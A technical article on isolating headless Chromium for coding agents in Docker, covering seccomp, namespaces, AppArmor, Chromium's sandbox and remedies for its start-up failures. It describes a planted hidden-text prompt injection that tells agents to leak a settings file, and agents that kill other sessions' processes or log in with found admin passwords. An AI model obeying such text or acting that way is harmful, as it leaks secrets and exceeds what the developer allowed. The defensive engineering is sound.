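# Running Headless Browsers for Coding Agents in Disposable Docker Containers

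## What a coding agent does with a browser, and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write, run and repair software, mostly by editing files and running shell commands. An agent that works on web applications also needs a browser, because source code alone rarely shows whether a page looks right. It usually gets a headless browser, a full browser engine that runs without a visible window and that another program controls. A browser runs code from every page it loads and may hold its user's logins, so some developers put the agent's browser in a container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network. They delete the container when the task ends.

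A developer is running a web shop on her laptop at localhost:3000, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. In a phone-width window, the "Buy" button covers the price, so she asks an agent to fix the layout. The agent is unsure of a rule in CSS, the language that sets a page's appearance, so it reads a public documentation page.

### The task, part by part

The model usually runs on a provider's servers. It receives whatever the agent program sends, which can include the developer's request, source files, command output, page text and screenshots. It returns text, some of which requests actions such as "edit this file" or "open this page", but it cannot act on the laptop directly. Anything in its input has already left the laptop, including any password the agent program sent from a file it opened.

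The agent program carries out those requests. It runs on the laptop under the developer's user account, so unless something restricts it, it can read and change every file that she can, including the shop's source code and her SSH keys, the files that log her in to other machines. It starts a shell to run commands. A command that searches the project for the button's style rule inherits the agent program's rights, except any removed by the command sandbox (the restrictions that the agent's software places on shell commands).

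One of those commands starts the development server, which turns the source code into pages and serves them on port 3000. The server runs the shop's code and every package the shop depends on. It typically reads a database password from a settings file, so it can also change whatever is in the database.

According to Chrome for Developers, `curl` downloads a page and prints the HTML as the server sent it, while headless Chrome with the `--dump-dom` flag parses the page, runs any script that might alter it, and prints the result. The flags `--screenshot --window-size=412,892` save a picture of the page at roughly the size of a phone, which is the evidence the agent needs about the button. The browser can read every page it loads, every cookie in its profile (the directory where it keeps logins and history), and every network address its machine can reach. It writes to that profile and to a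 downloads folder.

Headless Chrome was once a separate, smaller program. According to Kvitek's *Chrome Headless mode*, the old mode shared none of the desktop browser's own code, and the main program has not included it since Chrome 132. The headless browser on the laptop is now ordinary Chrome without the window, so a hostile page could attack nearly all the same code.

The last part is the control connection between the agent program and the browser. When a program launches Chrome with `--remote-debugging-port`, Chrome prints a network address on the local machine. Any program that connects to that address, not just the agent, can open pages, read them, run scripts inside them and collect their cookies. The agent uses this access to load the shop, measure the button and take a screenshot, and it repeats these steps after each edit.

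### The Linux mechanisms that confine a process

The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles the disk, memory and network hardware for all other programs. A system call is a request from a program to the kernel; the Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes it as the fundamental interface between the two. The development server makes one system call to open the shop's style sheet and another to accept a connection on port 3000. Nearly every mechanism that confines a Linux process works by having the kernel refuse these requests or change its answers to them.

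Docker defines an image as a read-only template and a container as a runnable instance of one. In the shop task, an image could hold Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, and the fonts and libraries it needs. Each task would start a fresh container from that image. Unlike virtual machines, containers on one machine share the operating system's kernel, as Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications* explains. The browser's system calls therefore go to the same kernel as those of the host's other processes.

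The container's separate view of the system comes from namespaces. A namespace gives the processes inside it what looks like their own copy of a shared resource. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight kinds, including those for network devices and ports, process numbers, mounted filesystems, and user identities. In the shop task, the development server listens on the laptop's localhost. A browser in its own network namespace has a separate localhost, so it can't reach the server at localhost:3000.

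Capabilities divide up the powers of root, the administrator account. The development server needs none of them to listen on port 3000, but a port below 1024 would require CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE. By default Docker starts containers with a restricted set, so root inside a container has far fewer powers than root on the host. The most important capability is CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which permits mounting filesystems, creating most kinds of namespace and many other operations. The Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)* notes that it can plausibly be called "the new root". Since Linux 3.8, however, a process has needed no privilege to create a user namespace, which lets an ordinary user hold administrator powers inside a confined view of the system. Chromium relies on this for its own sandbox, but Docker's default settings interfere with this.

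A seccomp filter is a list of the system calls that a process may make, and the kernel enforces it. Docker applies one to every container by default, which blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls and returns a permission error for them. The browser doesn't need most of the blocked calls, such as those that reboot the machine or load code into the kernel. Child processes inherit the filter. A process may add its own filters, but the kernel always applies the strictest result, so Chromium in a container can add restrictions to Docker's filter but can't remove any.

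According to Ubuntu Manpages, the kernel gives a seccomp filter only the system call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the current instruction, and up to six arguments as raw numbers. Many arguments are pointers, which are addresses of data in the process's memory, and a filter cannot read the data at those addresses. If it could, another thread of the same process could swap the data after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents immunity to this attack as an advantage of the design.

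A seccomp filter can check the numbers passed to a system call, but not the data a pointer refers to. To fetch the shop's page, the browser first calls `socket`, whose first argument is a number for the kind of network. Docker's filter checks that number and blocks the kind that gives access to the kernel's cryptographic functions, because of a flaw (CVE-2026-31431) that let a process gain privileges. The browser then calls `connect` with a pointer to the destination address, so a filter cannot by itself allow localhost:3000 and block other servers. File names are also passed as pointers, so a filter cannot allow access to the style sheet while blocking access to the SSH keys.

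Process creation has the same difficulty. The older call `clone` takes its options as a number, which Docker's filter checks to refuse new namespaces while allowing new processes. The newer `clone3` keeps its options in a structure in memory, which a filter cannot read. Berrangé, who needed to tell new threads from new processes in *seccomp*, a patch to the machine emulator QEMU, concluded that the only option was to block `clone3` entirely. The patch returns the error for "no such call", so the standard C library falls back to `clone`. These examples illustrate the kernel documentation's warning that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build one.

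The kernel has another mechanism for rules about particular files, the Linux security module, which permits or denies operations according to a policy. *Linux Security Module Usage*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives AppArmor and SELinux as examples. A module's checks run after the kernel has worked out which file a request concerns, so an AppArmor policy could let the browser read its fonts but not the developer's keys. On systems with AppArmor, Docker runs containers under a policy named `docker-default` unless the user chooses another. Docker describes this policy as "moderately protective", since it has to suit almost any application.

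### Four sources of harm

Suppose a script in an advertisement on the documentation site exploits a flaw in the browser. The attacker's code runs in the renderer, the browser process that parses pages and runs their scripts. Chromium's sandbox should confine it to that process. If the sandbox fails, the code gains the rights of the account that runs the browser. If the browser runs directly on the laptop, those rights cover the source code, the SSH keys and the developer's saved logins. In a container, they cover the container's files and any host directories she attached to it.

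Such code bypasses every rule in the agent program, so only a boundary around the browser process helps against it. The kernel or a virtual machine can enforce that boundary. Docker warns that a container's default capabilities and mounted directories may isolate it incompletely, either alone or in combination with a kernel flaw. Containers on the same host can also reach one another over the network by default, so the attacker's code could probe the neighboring container that holds the shop's database.

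A hostile page can also attack the model instead of the browser. The documentation page might contain a paragraph, in white text on a white background, that tells AI assistants to open the project's settings file and add its contents to a certain web address. Text that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction is called prompt injection. It works even when the browser behaves correctly, and a container around the browser does not help much, because the text leaves the container over the same control connection as every legitimate page the agent reads.

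In this case, the agent does damage with access it already has. It can read the settings file through the shell and send the contents out through the browser. If the browser is also logged in to the developer's email, the agent can send messages that the mail service can't distinguish from her own. The useful boundaries limit what the agent can combine: a command sandbox that keeps secrets out of the shell's reach, a browser with no personal logins, and a short list of permitted destinations for egress (traffic that leaves the container). Docker provides no such list by default, so a new container can connect to outside networks through the host. Even with all these limits, a model may still obey the planted text, but it can reach fewer secrets and send them to fewer places.

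An agent can cause harm even without an attacker. It may find another session using port 3000 to serve a different version of the shop, and kill that process to free the port. It may test the repaired button by placing orders while the settings file points at the live database. It may also exceed its task. For example, if the discounted price appears only to administrators and the agent comes across an administrator's password, it may log in. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) names accidental damage and credential exposure as the risks of giving agents unrestricted access, and recommends sandboxing by default.

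Ordinary limits on access prevent most of these problems. A session in its own container cannot kill another session's processes, and an agent with a test account and a test database cannot place real orders. Written instructions are a weaker safeguard because the model may not follow them correctly. Letting the agent send commands to Docker's background service, for example so that it can launch its own browser containers, undoes these limits. The agent could then start a container with write access to the host's entire disk, which in effect gives it control of the developer's laptop.

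The remaining source of harm is code that the agent has just installed or written. To fix the grid, the agent might add a small layout package from a public registry. Packages can run a script in the shell during installation. Part of the package then runs in the development server, which has the database password, and part runs in the browser as a script on the shop's own page. An address on the developer's own machine can therefore serve code that nobody has read. If the control connection listens on the same machine without protection, code in the development server can also control the browser and use any logins the browser holds.

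In this case, putting only the browser in a container is not enough, because the package runs mostly outside that container. The shell and the development server need their own boundary, and the browser's files and control connection should be outside it. Code that is merely faulty requires less protection. A script with an endless loop can exhaust the laptop's memory, but Docker can limit a container's memory and processor time through control groups, a kernel feature for allocating resources.

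### Isolation and disposability

All the boundaries so far isolate a process by limiting what it can reach. Disposability instead limits how long damage lasts, because a disposable container exists for one task or session, and the developer or her tools then delete it with everything written inside it.

Docker can discard a browser's state with little overhead because of how it stores files. The image stays read-only, and each container gets a writable layer on top, which holds the browser's profile, cookies and downloads. Removing the container deletes that layer, and the next container starts from the unchanged image. A stopped container keeps its layer and can be started again with its old contents, unless the `--rm` flag told Docker to remove it on exit. Anything in persistent storage remains even after the container is removed.

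A container can be disposable or isolated without being both. One that runs for months may be well isolated, but anything a hostile page plants in the browser's profile is still there for later tasks. A container that lasts five minutes offers little protection if it has write access to the developer's home directory. The shop task also has to save a corrected style sheet outside the container. A malicious change can leave through the same directory and remain after the container is deleted, so someone has to read the change.

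Tools differ in how much they discard between runs. Thoughtworks contrasts Shuru, which starts microVMs (small virtual machines, each with its own kernel) that reset on every run, with Sprites, which keeps an environment's state and can return it to a saved checkpoint. Thoughtworks says the choice depends on each team's priorities for security, cost and continuity of work. For a browser, continuity mostly means staying logged in, but saved logins are also what an attacker would most like to find in a profile kept after its task ends. Deleting the environment removes any malware but also the browser's logs and screenshots, so a developer who suspects an attack may have nothing left to examine.

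Deleting the container does not retrieve data that has already left it. If the planted paragraph on the documentation page caused the agent to send out the database password, that password works until someone changes it. If the agent sent a login cookie, the website will usually keep accepting it until it expires or the developer ends the session at the site, even after the browser is gone.

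## Chromium's own sandbox and why it often fails to start in Docker

Chromium splits its work among several processes so that the code most exposed to attack has the fewest privileges. When the agent opens the documentation page, the browser process (Chromium's privileged main process) makes the network connection and stores any cookies. A renderer parses the page and runs its scripts, and the GPU process draws the result. Chromium creates each renderer by copying the zygote, a template process that it starts early. Renderers inherit any restrictions Chromium has placed on the zygote.

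According to Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing*, renderers need tight limits because they handle untrusted input and are "likely to be compromised". To get a file or a connection, a renderer has to send a message to the browser process, which can refuse. Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* describes the browser process itself as completely unsandboxed. Chrome also keeps data from different origins (roughly, different websites) in different renderers, a design known as site isolation. If an advertisement on the documentation site takes over its renderer, that renderer should hold no data from the shop's administration page, even when that page is open in the next tab.

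### Two layers of restrictions

On Linux, Chromium restricts renderers in two layers. The first removes access to files, other processes and the network. The second limits which system calls a renderer can make, so an attacker has less kernel code to probe for flaws.

The first layer begins when the browser process starts the zygote. According to the Launchpad bug report *Support the unprivileged namespace sandbox*, the browser process has the kernel create a new process in three new namespaces, for users, process numbers and the network. The user namespace provides the administrator powers that an ordinary user needs to create the other two. The zygote cannot see or signal the browser process from its own process-number namespace, and its network namespace has no connection to the outside.

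The files take an extra trick. Linux lets a suitably privileged process change its root directory, the top of the file tree it can see, with a call named `chroot`. Chromium wants that directory to be empty, and it also has to be one in which nobody can create a subdirectory, since a process could use a subdirectory to climb back out. Comments in the sandbox code of Chromium (2013) explain the solution:

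1. The process starts a short-lived child that shares its filesystem settings, including the root directory.
2. The child changes the shared root to `/proc/self/fdinfo`, a directory that the kernel generates for that child alone and that cannot hold subdirectories.
3. The child exits, and its directory disappears from `/proc`.

The surviving process has a root directory that no longer exists. The code checks that `/proc` is inaccessible. A companion function then drops every capability and confirms that none remains, so the sandboxed process has administrator powers only while it sets up its confinement.

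Before version 43, Chromium built this layer with a setuid helper, a small program that runs as root no matter who starts it. The helper creates the PID and network namespaces, gives up root, and starts the zygote. Chromium still maintains the helper for older kernels, but prefers user namespaces because they don't require a program on disk that runs as root.

The second layer is a seccomp filter. Chromium compiles a separate filter for each type of process, and the kernel runs it on every system call that process makes. When a renderer makes a call that the filter doesn't allow, the kernel can send the renderer a signal instead of failing the call. Chromium's code then returns an error, imitates the call, or passes the request to another process that may carry it out. Unlike the renderers, the GPU process relies on seccomp for both layers.

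Neither layer would be enough alone. If a renderer with a strict filter could write into the memory of a process with a looser one, it could make that process issue the calls that the renderer's own filter forbids. Chromium's documentation lists several ways to do this, including the debugging call `ptrace` and the files under `/proc`. The first layer blocks them by hiding the other processes and the files. It also cuts off the network, which is hard to do with a filter that can check only the raw numbers in a system call.

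A developer can check which restrictions are active by opening `chrome://sandbox` for the renderers and `chrome://gpu` for the GPU process.

### What a compromised renderer can still do

Chrome's security notices often describe flaws that let a page run code "inside a sandbox". Puppeteer Guide's *Always run Chrome/Chromium with the sandbox* quotes one such notice from 2026, for CVE-2026-4678, a memory error in WebGPU, the interface pages use to access graphics hardware. In Chrome versions before 146.0.7680.165, a crafted page could exploit the error to run arbitrary code.

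Even with both layers on, that code can read everything in its own renderer. On the documentation page that is very little, but on the shop's administration page it would include customer names and any password the agent had just typed. The code can also change what the page displays, and so what the agent reads. Like any page, it can make network requests through the browser process.

An attacker can also use those messages to escape the sandbox. If the browser process mishandles one, the attacker may be able to run code in it with all of its rights. Theori says most Chrome exploits therefore need at least two bugs, one to take over a sandboxed process and another to escape.

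The second bug can also be in the kernel. Google Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes CVE-2025-38236, a memory error in how Linux 6.9 and later handled MSG_OOB, a little-used option for messages between processes on the same machine. Chrome never used the option, but its renderer filter allowed it. Linux developers have since fixed the flaw, and Chrome now blocks the option in renderers. A container around the browser adds little protection against such a flaw, because the renderer's system calls go to the host's kernel.

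### How the start fails

In the revision of the start-up code that Chromium (2012) published, which is not the latest, the browser process decides on a sandbox in this order:

1. If the command line contains `--no-sandbox`, skip all the remaining checks.
2. If the user is root, print an error and exit.
3. If a test shows that user namespaces work, use them.
4. Otherwise, if the setuid helper is installed, use that.
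5. Otherwise, stop with the message "No usable sandbox!"

When a developer starts Chromium in a container as an ordinary user with Docker's default settings, the first two checks don't apply, so Chromium tests for user namespaces. It tries to start a child process in a new user namespace, then drops the child's capabilities and has it create a second user namespace inside the first. The second step detects systems such as Debian Jessie, which reserved user namespaces for privileged users. In Docker, the test fails at the first step.

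Chromium's sandbox often fails to start in Docker because Docker's seccomp filter blocks `clone` calls that create new namespaces. Each bit in the call's flags argument switches one option on or off. Rust Digger, a site that analyzes Rust code, hosts a copy of a Docker-style profile that lets an ordinary container call `clone` only if seven of these bits are off. The profile specifies them with the value 2114060288 (0x7E020000), and they stand for new mount, control-group, hostname, inter-process communication, user, process-ID and network namespaces.

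To start an ordinary process, a program can pass `clone` the number 17, which requests a signal when the child exits. This sets none of the seven bits the filter checks, so the filter allows it. Chromium's test adds 268435456, the bit for a new user namespace, and the filter returns a permission error. The newer call `clone3` doesn't avoid the block, because Docker's filter returns a "no such call" error for it. Berrangé made that change to Docker's profile so that programs would fall back to `clone`.

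Without Docker's seccomp filter, the kernel would probably have let Chromium create a user namespace. According to Docker's list of blocked calls, the kernel already requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN for new namespaces, except user namespaces, and Chromium relies on that exception.

Chromium is designed to handle systems that refuse user namespaces, so when it gets a permission error, it looks for the setuid helper. If the image doesn't include one, the developer sees "No usable sandbox!" If it does, Chromium starts the zygote through the helper, which requests new process ID (PID) and network namespaces. Docker's filter blocks this request too. According to its source code (Chromium, 2012), the helper retries without the network namespace only if the kernel reports that it doesn't support the options. On any other error it gives up, because continuing would weaken the sandbox. It then prints "Failed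 to move to new namespace", followed by the namespaces it requested and the error, usually "Operation not permitted".

The two messages therefore have the same cause. The second one also means the helper is already installed, so reinstalling it won't help.

### Root and Ubuntu's restriction

Many developers never reach the namespace error because Chromium refuses to start its sandbox as root, and Docker runs a container's programs as root unless the image or the command names another user. Chromium prints "Running as root without --no-sandbox is not supported" and exits. The message reads like advice to add the flag, and adding it does make the browser start. A developer who creates an ordinary user instead gets past this check, but Docker's filter then blocks the sandbox.

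Another obstacle is that since version 23.10, Ubuntu has used AppArmor to restrict which unprivileged programs may use user namespaces. Its developers knew this would break legitimate software. In *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, Garcia describes a search of the whole Ubuntu archive for programs that depend on unprivileged user namespaces.

Ubuntu exempts programs from the restriction by their location on disk, according to Chromium's guide. Google Chrome's stable release has an exemption at its usual path, and Ubuntu's own Chromium package gets one when it runs, but other copies don't. GitLab's *unprivileged_userns profile interferes with Chromium sandbox* reports the "No usable sandbox" error on Ubuntu 24.04 with ungoogled-chromium, a modified version that no AppArmor profile covered. A Chromium that an automation library downloads into the developer's home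 directory can fail in the same way. Recent versions of the error message mention Ubuntu 23.10, as a log in TeamDev's *AppArmor Restrictions* shows. The restriction can also affect command sandboxes. According to Claude Code's *Sandboxing*, the tool bubblewrap needs its own AppArmor exemption on Ubuntu 24.04, and inside Docker it may need a mode that considerably weakens the sandbox.

Chromium's guide gives three remedies for a browser that runs directly on the host. The developer can turn off the restriction for the whole machine, which is the easiest and least safe option. She can write an AppArmor profile that exempts any program named `chrome` in a certain directory, but an attacker who can create a file with that name there also gets the exemption. Or she can point Chromium to the setuid helper, which the guide describes as the safest option although this older sandbox may be slightly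 weaker.

AppArmor is part of the host's kernel, so on an Ubuntu host it may also affect a browser in a container, depending on the profile that Docker applies. A command in Docker's documentation helps tell the causes apart. It starts a Debian container with `seccomp=unconfined` and runs `unshare --map-root-user --user sh -c whoami`, which creates a user namespace and prints the user's name inside it. If that fails even with Docker's seccomp filter off, something else is blocking the namespace, and on an Ubuntu host AppArmor is the first thing to check.

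### What each remedy grants

Developers commonly use five remedies for the failure in Docker, and they differ a great deal in how much they give away.

| Remedy | What it grants | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| `--no-sandbox` | All the rights of the browser's user account, and every system call that Docker's filter allows | Any code that takes over a renderer |
| `--cap-add=SYS_ADMIN` | CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and a looser Docker filter | Root processes get the capability; the looser filter covers every process in the container |
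| `--security-opt seccomp=unconfined` | Every system call, subject to capabilities and AppArmor | Every process in the container, apart from those that Chromium filters itself |
| Setuid helper | Root's rights inside the container while it sets up the sandbox, but Docker's defaults still refuse its request | The helper |
| Non-root user, with a profile that allows `clone`, `setns` and `unshare` | Permission to create and join namespaces | Every process in the container |

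`--no-sandbox` is the only remedy in the table that removes protection from the browser itself. Chromium's documentation describes it as a switch for testing, and the error message suggests it for people who "want to live dangerously". Many published commands combine it with `--disable-setuid-sandbox`, which then has no effect because Chromium has already skipped every check in the start-up code above. Used alone, `--disable-setuid-sandbox` rules out only the old helper, and Chromium still tries user namespaces.

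Adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN removes the error because Docker adjusts its filter to the container's capabilities. In the copy of the filter on Rust Digger, one rule lets a container with that capability make 24 more system calls, including `mount`, `bpf` (which loads small programs into the kernel) and `clone` with any options. Chromium needs only a couple of these. Root in the container also gains the capability, which the Linux man-pages call "the new root", so an attacker can do much more with a flaw in any program that runs as root there.

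Setting `seccomp=unconfined` gives root no extra capabilities, but it lets every process attempt all the system calls that Docker normally blocks. Docker blocks some of them, such as the `io_uring` family, because attackers have used flaws in them to break out of containers.

The setuid helper works on an ordinary Ubuntu machine but not in a default container. Even with Docker's filter off, the kernel requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN for the namespaces the helper requests, and Docker withholds that capability from the container's root. Docker's `no-new-privileges` option, which is commonly recommended for hardening, also prevents the helper from becoming root because it stops programs from gaining privileges when they start. The helper's warning message lists this as a likely cause of the failure.

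### Playwright's rule, line by line

Playwright, Microsoft's browser control library, documents the last remedy in the table. Its *Docker* page tells developers who visit untrusted websites to run the browser as a separate user and to load a copy of Docker's default profile with one extra rule, a JSON entry with six fields.

The first field, `comment`, reads "Allow create user namespaces". It has no effect, and it describes less than the rule permits.

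The next field, `names`, lists the three system calls that deal with namespaces: `clone`, `setns` and `unshare`. `clone` starts a new process, optionally in new namespaces. `unshare` moves the calling process into new namespaces, and `setns` moves it into an existing one. Chromium's test for user namespaces uses `clone` and then `unshare`. The sandbox code described above never calls `setns`, so Chromium may not need that permission.

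By default, the profile returns a permission error for any system call that has no rule. A rule with the action `SCMP_ACT_ALLOW` permits the call it names.

The most important line is the empty `args`, which could have restricted the call's arguments as Docker's own rule for `clone` does. Because it is empty, the rule allows `clone` with any flags, including the seven namespace flags that Docker's rule checks for. The rule therefore allows every kind of namespace the three calls can create, although its comment mentions only user namespaces.

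Docker uses `includes` and `excludes` to limit a rule to containers with a particular capability or processor type. Both are also empty here, so the rule applies to every container.

The rule permits system calls but grants no capabilities. An unprivileged process still can't create a network namespace directly, because that requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN. It must first create a user namespace, where it holds CAP_SYS_ADMIN over whatever belongs to that namespace. This is enough for Chromium to build its sandbox, and it gives the process no new power over the container's existing network or files.

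The developer has to add the rule to a complete copy of Docker's profile, because a file with only this rule and the usual default of refusing everything else would block nearly every system call a program makes. The developer also has to keep the copy up to date. For example, a copy saved before CVE-2026-31431 lacks the socket block that Docker added in response. Docker recommends against changing the default profile at all.

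### How Playwright came to leave the sandbox off

Playwright's documentation for version 1.1.0 "strongly discouraged" running Chromium without a sandbox and recommended user namespaces as the way to get one. It suggested `--no-sandbox` only to developers who "absolutely trust" the pages they open. The Docker instructions included a seccomp profile credited to Jessie Frazelle, who had published one for running Chrome in a container.

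In July 2020, *feat* (Lushnikov, 2020), a change to Playwright's code, added a `chromiumSandbox` option and set it to true by default. The Docker command in Playwright's documentation for version 1.3.0 still loaded a profile, with the same three calls as today.

The opposite case is Playwright's *fix*, an undated change from a maintainer's own copy of the code. It passes `--no-sandbox` by default and deletes the special profile that Docker required for the sandbox. The maintainer wrote that many users were struggling with the sandbox even with the profile, so the "majority ends up using `--no-sandbox` anyway". Playwright may not have adopted that exact change, but it did adopt the policy. Its *BrowserType*, which covers versions up to 1.60, says that `chromiumSandbox` defaults to false.

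The maintainer's reasoning makes sense for Playwright's original purpose. A team that tests its own website trusts the pages, and if most users switch the sandbox off, enabling it by default mainly generates support requests. But a coding agent may use the same library to read a stranger's documentation, and the sandbox stays off unless the agent's developers turn it on.

Playwright's Docker image runs browsers as root, which disables the Chromium sandbox. Playwright's current Docker page says this is fine for trusted test code, but recommends the user `pwuser` and the seccomp profile for scraping and crawling. Yet it also says the image is for testing and development only, and advises against visiting untrusted websites with it. For "weird errors" during local development, the page suggests `--cap-add=SYS_ADMIN`, without explaining how much more privilege this grants than the seccomp profile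 does.

The user and the profile make the sandbox possible but don't turn it on. The developer also has to set `chromiumSandbox: true` in the program that starts the browser, because the option defaults to false. Forgetting it causes no error, so it is worth checking `chrome://sandbox` to see whether the sandbox is on.

Browserless, a project that offers browsers as Docker images, has the same problem as Playwright. In *Start browser with sandbox enabled* on GitHub, a user asked why Chrome always started without its sandbox. A reply explained that browserless adds the flag that disables it because browserless doesn't come with a seccomp profile, and that this is a common pitfall.

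### Whether the container makes the sandbox redundant

Many developers accept `--no-sandbox` because the container already confines the browser. They reason that if a hostile page takes over a renderer, the attacker gets only a container that will be gone in ten minutes. This is reasonable when the container holds nothing of value and can reach only the one site the browser visits, but the agent's browser in the shop task doesn't meet those conditions.

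An unsandboxed renderer runs with all the rights of the browser's user account, so it can open the profile directory and copy the cookies of every site the browser has logged in to. Site isolation still puts the shop's administration page and the documentation page in separate renderers, but little protects those processes from each other. Code in one may be able to attach to the other as a debugger would, or read the other site's data from the disk.

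If the developer mounted the project directory so the agent can save screenshots there, the attacker can also edit the shop's source code, and those edits remain after the container is deleted.

The control connection is exposed in the same way. An unsandboxed renderer shares the container's localhost, so it can connect if Chromium listens for commands there. It could then open the developer's webmail in a new tab and read it without attacking the browser process. A sandboxed renderer has its own localhost and can't make that connection directly. It also can't connect to the database in the neighboring container except through the browser process, which applies the browser's usual rules to the request.

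Disabling Chromium's sandbox puts even the host at greater risk. Docker's filter allows most system calls because it has to work for almost any program, while Chromium's can be stricter because it only has to work for a renderer. With `--no-sandbox`, a hostile page that has taken over a renderer can try to exploit any kernel flaw reachable through the system calls Docker allows.

At least one project has treated `--no-sandbox` as a security flaw. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, used to start Chromium with this flag in its browser container. OpenClaw's *GHSA-43x4-g22p-3hrq* (2026) says that the flag weakened the browser's isolation and made flaws in the renderer more damaging. The problem is also in the public list of vulnerabilities, in an entry that GitLab's *CVE-2026-32046* (2026) dates to March 3, 2026. OpenClaw no longer uses the flag by default, and users who want it must set an environment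 variable. The project also added checks that find containers created before the fix, because they would keep starting the browser with the flag until someone recreated them.

The advisory describes a weakness but doesn't report an attack, so it can't show how often this matters. Its reasoning still applies to any browser container that holds more than one site's data.

### The price of allowing user namespaces

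The better objection to Chromium's sandbox in Docker is that it needs user namespaces, which let ordinary processes reach more kernel code. Kernel developers wrote much of that code when only trusted administrators could reach it. Exposing it gives an attacker more places to search for flaws, a risk that Chromium's own guide to the Ubuntu restriction acknowledges.

Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes one example, CVE-2025-38617, a flaw in packet sockets, which let programs send and receive raw network traffic. The flaw was in the kernel from 2005 until version 6.16. An attacker needs the CAP_NET_RAW capability to reach it, and any process that can create a user namespace can obtain that capability inside it. From there, Calif's exploit gained full control of the machine and escaped from a container.

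Ubuntu restricts user namespaces because of attacks like this. The Ubuntu 24.04 release notes, as quoted in a message on the edubuntu-bugs mailing list, explain how to turn the restriction off and warn that doing so removes protection against kernel exploits that abuse user namespaces.

A stricter version of Playwright's rule could check the options of `clone` and `unshare` and allow only the three kinds of namespace Chromium uses. This wouldn't remove the risk, because those three include user and network namespaces, and creating both gives a process raw network access of its own. Keeping Docker's defaults doesn't fully remove the risk either. Docker has long given a container's root CAP_NET_RAW, so a browser that runs as root with `--no-sandbox` may be able to reach the packet-socket code without creating any namespace.

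Which risk is greater depends mostly on who can use the new permission. The profile applies to the whole container, but a sandboxed renderer gains little from it, because Chromium has already dropped the renderer's capabilities and added a much narrower filter on top of Docker's. If the container holds only the browser, a hostile page needs a flaw in the renderer and a way out of Chromium's sandbox before it can create a user namespace and try a third flaw in the kernel. A kernel flaw that the renderer's own filter leaves exposed, such as the one Project Zero found, would let it skip the sandbox escape, but those should be rarer. With `--no-sandbox`, the page needs only the renderer flaw to steal the cookies, plus one kernel flaw that Docker's filter leaves exposed to attack the host. For a browser that reads the open web, the profile is the better choice.

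The answer changes if the agent's shell shares the container. When the agent installs the small layout package for the shop's grid, the package's install script runs with the same seccomp profile as the browser. The script can therefore create a user namespace and attack the kernel without any flaw in Chromium. So can the development server and everything it loads. The profile protects the browser from web pages but exposes more of the host's kernel to code that nobody has read. If the developer puts the browser in its own container, she can keep Docker's default profile for the shell and allow namespaces only where Chromium needs them.

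## Where the browser runs: command sandbox, desktop application or separate container

An agent can look up a CSS rule without a browser by downloading the documentation page and reading its text, provided the server sends that text in the HTML. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool named WebFetch for this. According to the company's *Choose a sandbox environment*, WebFetch runs inside the Claude Code process and doesn't start arbitrary code. The page's scripts don't run, so an attacker who controls the page has to rely mostly on prompt injection.

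An agent can't tell from a page's HTML alone whether the "Buy" button covers the price, because the button's position depends on the style sheet, the fonts and often a script. To lay out the page, run its scripts and take screenshots, the agent can use a headless shell, a standalone build of Chrome's old headless mode. The shell needs the same isolation as full Chrome.

Smaller browsers can fail on complicated pages. Ian (2026), in *Shipped*, describes testing VS Code, a code editor that can run as a web page, with a minimal Chromium built for Amazon's Lambda service. The browser was handling simple pages within an hour but crashed every time it tried to draw the editor. A task may also need a full browser with a visible window so that a developer who has to sign in can type her password into the page herself, without passing it through the model.

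### How agents confine shell commands

An agent can most easily start a browser with a shell command, just as it starts the development server, but many agents restrict such commands. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that their designs converge on execution isolation.

The usual tools for sandboxing commands are Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and both Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, use them. Seatbelt is built into macOS and checks a process's operations against a policy. Bubblewrap starts a command in new namespaces and shows it only the files that the caller has mounted. Any process that a sandboxed command starts inherits the command's limits, according to Anthropic and to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Codex sandboxes commands by default, but Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on.

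Claude Code's sandbox normally lets a command write only to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. The command can read nearly everything on the computer, including SSH keys, unless the user blocks those paths.

A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no outside connection, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks its direct connections. The proxy checks each connection's hostname against a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first.

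### Why a browser fits badly there

A browser conflicts with nearly all of these limits. They suit a compiler or test runner, which works on the project's files, contacts a few known servers and then exits.

A browser running inside the command sandbox has to build its own sandbox. On Linux, Chromium tries to create a user namespace inside the one bubblewrap has already created. The kernel allows this nesting, but Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces may block it. The exemption Anthropic recommends on Ubuntu 24.04 covers bubblewrap but not the commands run inside it. On macOS, the command sandbox and Chromium's renderer sandbox both use Seatbelt, and a process already running under one Seatbelt policy usually can't apply another. Developers tend to get around both problems with `--no-sandbox`, which by default leaves the SSH keys readable to a compromised renderer.

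Chromium's processes also have to exchange messages, which they do on Linux through Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. Command sandboxes often block these sockets because some lead to powerful services, such as Docker's. *Commit graph* (2026), a mirror of Codex's change history, describes a seccomp filter that Codex uses when it sends a command's traffic through a proxy. The filter allows internet sockets but blocks Unix sockets and `socketpair`, the call that creates two connected sockets. Chromium probably can't start under that filter, even with `--no-sandbox`.

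Local ports are another obstacle. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives each command its own localhost, so a browser started by one command can't reach a development server started by another. The agent would have to start both from the same command.

On macOS, turning on the `allowLocalBinding` setting lets sandboxed commands listen on ports and connect to any port on localhost. Anthropic warns that a local service without authentication, such as a debugger, can then act outside the sandbox on the command's behalf. This applies to the control port of any other Chrome on the laptop.

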